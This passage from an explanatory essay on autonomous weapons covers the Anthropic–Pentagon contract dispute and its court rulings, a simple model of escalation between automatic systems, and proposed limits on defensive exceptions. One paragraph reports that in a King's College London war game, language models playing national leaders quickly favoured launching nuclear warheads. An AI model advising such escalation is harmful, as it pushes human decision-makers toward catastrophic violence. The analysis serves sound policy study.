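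Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denied ever asking for a role in approving operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy, which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

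The two sides agree that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence. Michael said that the company then offered another for drone swarms, and that he rejected this approach because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account of the talks.

Critics see this as the clearest example of the missile case supporting a wider claim, because Michael used the case to argue against any general restriction. It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon wanted automatic attack. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, and the "all lawful uses" wording would have left Directive 3000.09 in force. The talks also suggest that a drafter can separate missile defence from other uses, but the Pentagon objected to having to negotiate each new exception with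 a supplier.

The talks failed, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August the district court ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. A federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges voted two to one to accept the government's finding that Anthropic could manipulate its software. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). These rulings concern the government's power over its suppliers and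 do not settle whether AI should control weapons.

### Automatic systems that react to each other

Critics also worry that automatic systems could start or widen a war. Suppose two fleets face each other in a crisis, and both have systems that return fire without an order. One system misclassifies a decoy as a missile and launches an interceptor. The other classifies the interceptor as an attack and fires at the ship that launched it. Each side's sensors are then detecting real weapons, although neither commander has chosen to fight.

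Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many further shots each shot provokes. Call the average number *k*. If *k* is less than 1, the expected total, including the first shot, is

*N* = 1/(1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.2, one mistaken shot leads to an average total of 1.25 shots, including the first. If *k* is 0.8, the average total is five. If *k* is 1.2, each round is larger on average than the one before, and the expected total after ten rounds of replies is about 32. At 20 seconds a round, ten rounds take a little over three minutes, less time than the captain of the Vincennes had to decide about a single aircraft.

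A short-range gun keeps *k* low because its rounds rarely threaten the other fleet. Long-range interceptors raise it somewhat, since an enemy may mistake their launch for an attack. Automatic strikes on launchers raise it most, because each one is a real attack. The worry about escalation is therefore much stronger for systems that strike back at launchers than for those that only intercept missiles.

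War on the Rocks warns that AI also shortens the time people have to make decisions and that human review can become a formality. It cites reports that officers in Gaza spent 20 seconds on each target that an algorithm had identified. The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that many experts and governments worry that using AI in nuclear operations will make miscalculation more likely.

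The Pentagon told The Washington Post that a human remains in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That pledge does not cover the advice leaders receive. In a war game at King's College London, many leading language models quickly favoured launching warheads. The models played leaders and did not control missiles, so the result is more relevant to AI advisers than to automatic defences.

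Defenders of the exception reply that strong defences make war less likely, because a commander who expects to survive a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. If an automatic gun saves a ship, the ship's government can also spend hours finding out who fired and why before deciding how to respond. Fear of an attack can lead a unit to fire on the wrong target. The Iranian unit that shot down Flight 752 was expecting American retaliation.

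The reply holds best for defences that protect a side's own ships and launchers, because they reduce what an enemy gains by attacking first. A shield over a whole country can have the opposite effect. Suppose each side has 20 missiles, and one side builds a shield that can stop eight. The shield cannot stop an attack by all 20, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 12 of the enemy's missiles, it can stop the remaining eight. The enemy can work this out too, and may fire before it loses the 12. The reply is therefore harder to apply to a national shield such as Golden Dome than to a gun on a frigate.

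There is little evidence about how often automatic systems would trigger each other. The shootdowns described earlier did not start such exchanges, but most of them involved friendly aircraft, whose owners had no reason to fire back.

### Limits that could hold the line

A rule that merely permits "defensive" systems would be easy to stretch, because a strike on a launcher also has a defensive purpose. The UN experts' decision to disregard a system's purpose avoids that problem but leaves the defensive exception undefined. A firmer rule would list the features that justify it:

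- The weapon may fire automatically only at uncrewed objects heading for the place it protects.
- It may never fire automatically at the place an attack came from. Any return fire needs a new human order.
- If the crew has time to judge each target, a person must approve each shot. The navy or army must write down beforehand how many seconds and how many targets count as too few and too many.
- Automatic mode ends after a fixed time or number of engagements unless a person renews it.
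- A new type of target or a new mission requires a new review.

Ship defence against a low-flying missile would pass. A counter-drone gun would pass only against a large group of drones. Strikes on launchers and drones that hunt vehicles or people would both fail. Michael's objection to exceptions applies here too, because nobody can list every future threat. The last item partly answers this objection by letting officials add new uses after examining them.

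Other proposals regulate automatic weapons without separating defence from attack. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* describes a suggestion by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, that commanders assign weights to the items on a law-of-war checklist. The machine would apply the weights, and a log would show who had set them. That could help establish responsibility, but a commander could set weights for an attack as easily as for a defence. The institute also doubts that a warship's practice of choosing among preset programmes will suit every weapon, because a warship is slow and largely defensive, and has many people aboard who can make the choice.

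Hardware can enforce some limits better than a document can. A Phalanx cannot go looking for targets because it is bolted to a ship and has a short range. This may be why automatic guns existed for decades without leading to automatic weapons that seek out targets. But those decades are weak evidence of restraint, since drones that could recognise a tank were not available for most of that time. A drone's limits are largely in software, which its owner can change quickly.

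Outsiders would need records to know whether a written rule was working. Governments could publish how many weapons they have approved for automatic fire, what types of target each may engage, and every exemption and waiver. Inspectors with security clearance could compare the logs with the approvals and check how often crews used automatic mode when no attack came. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises the secrecy and weak safeguards around British military AI. The American targeting doctrine became public only because a news agency obtained it.

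An automatic system for striking launchers would meet a real military need but break the rule above. If the Ministry of Defence or the Pentagon publicly rejected such a system because it broke the rule, that would be the first good evidence that the exception has a limit. Approving the same system as missile defence would support the critics.
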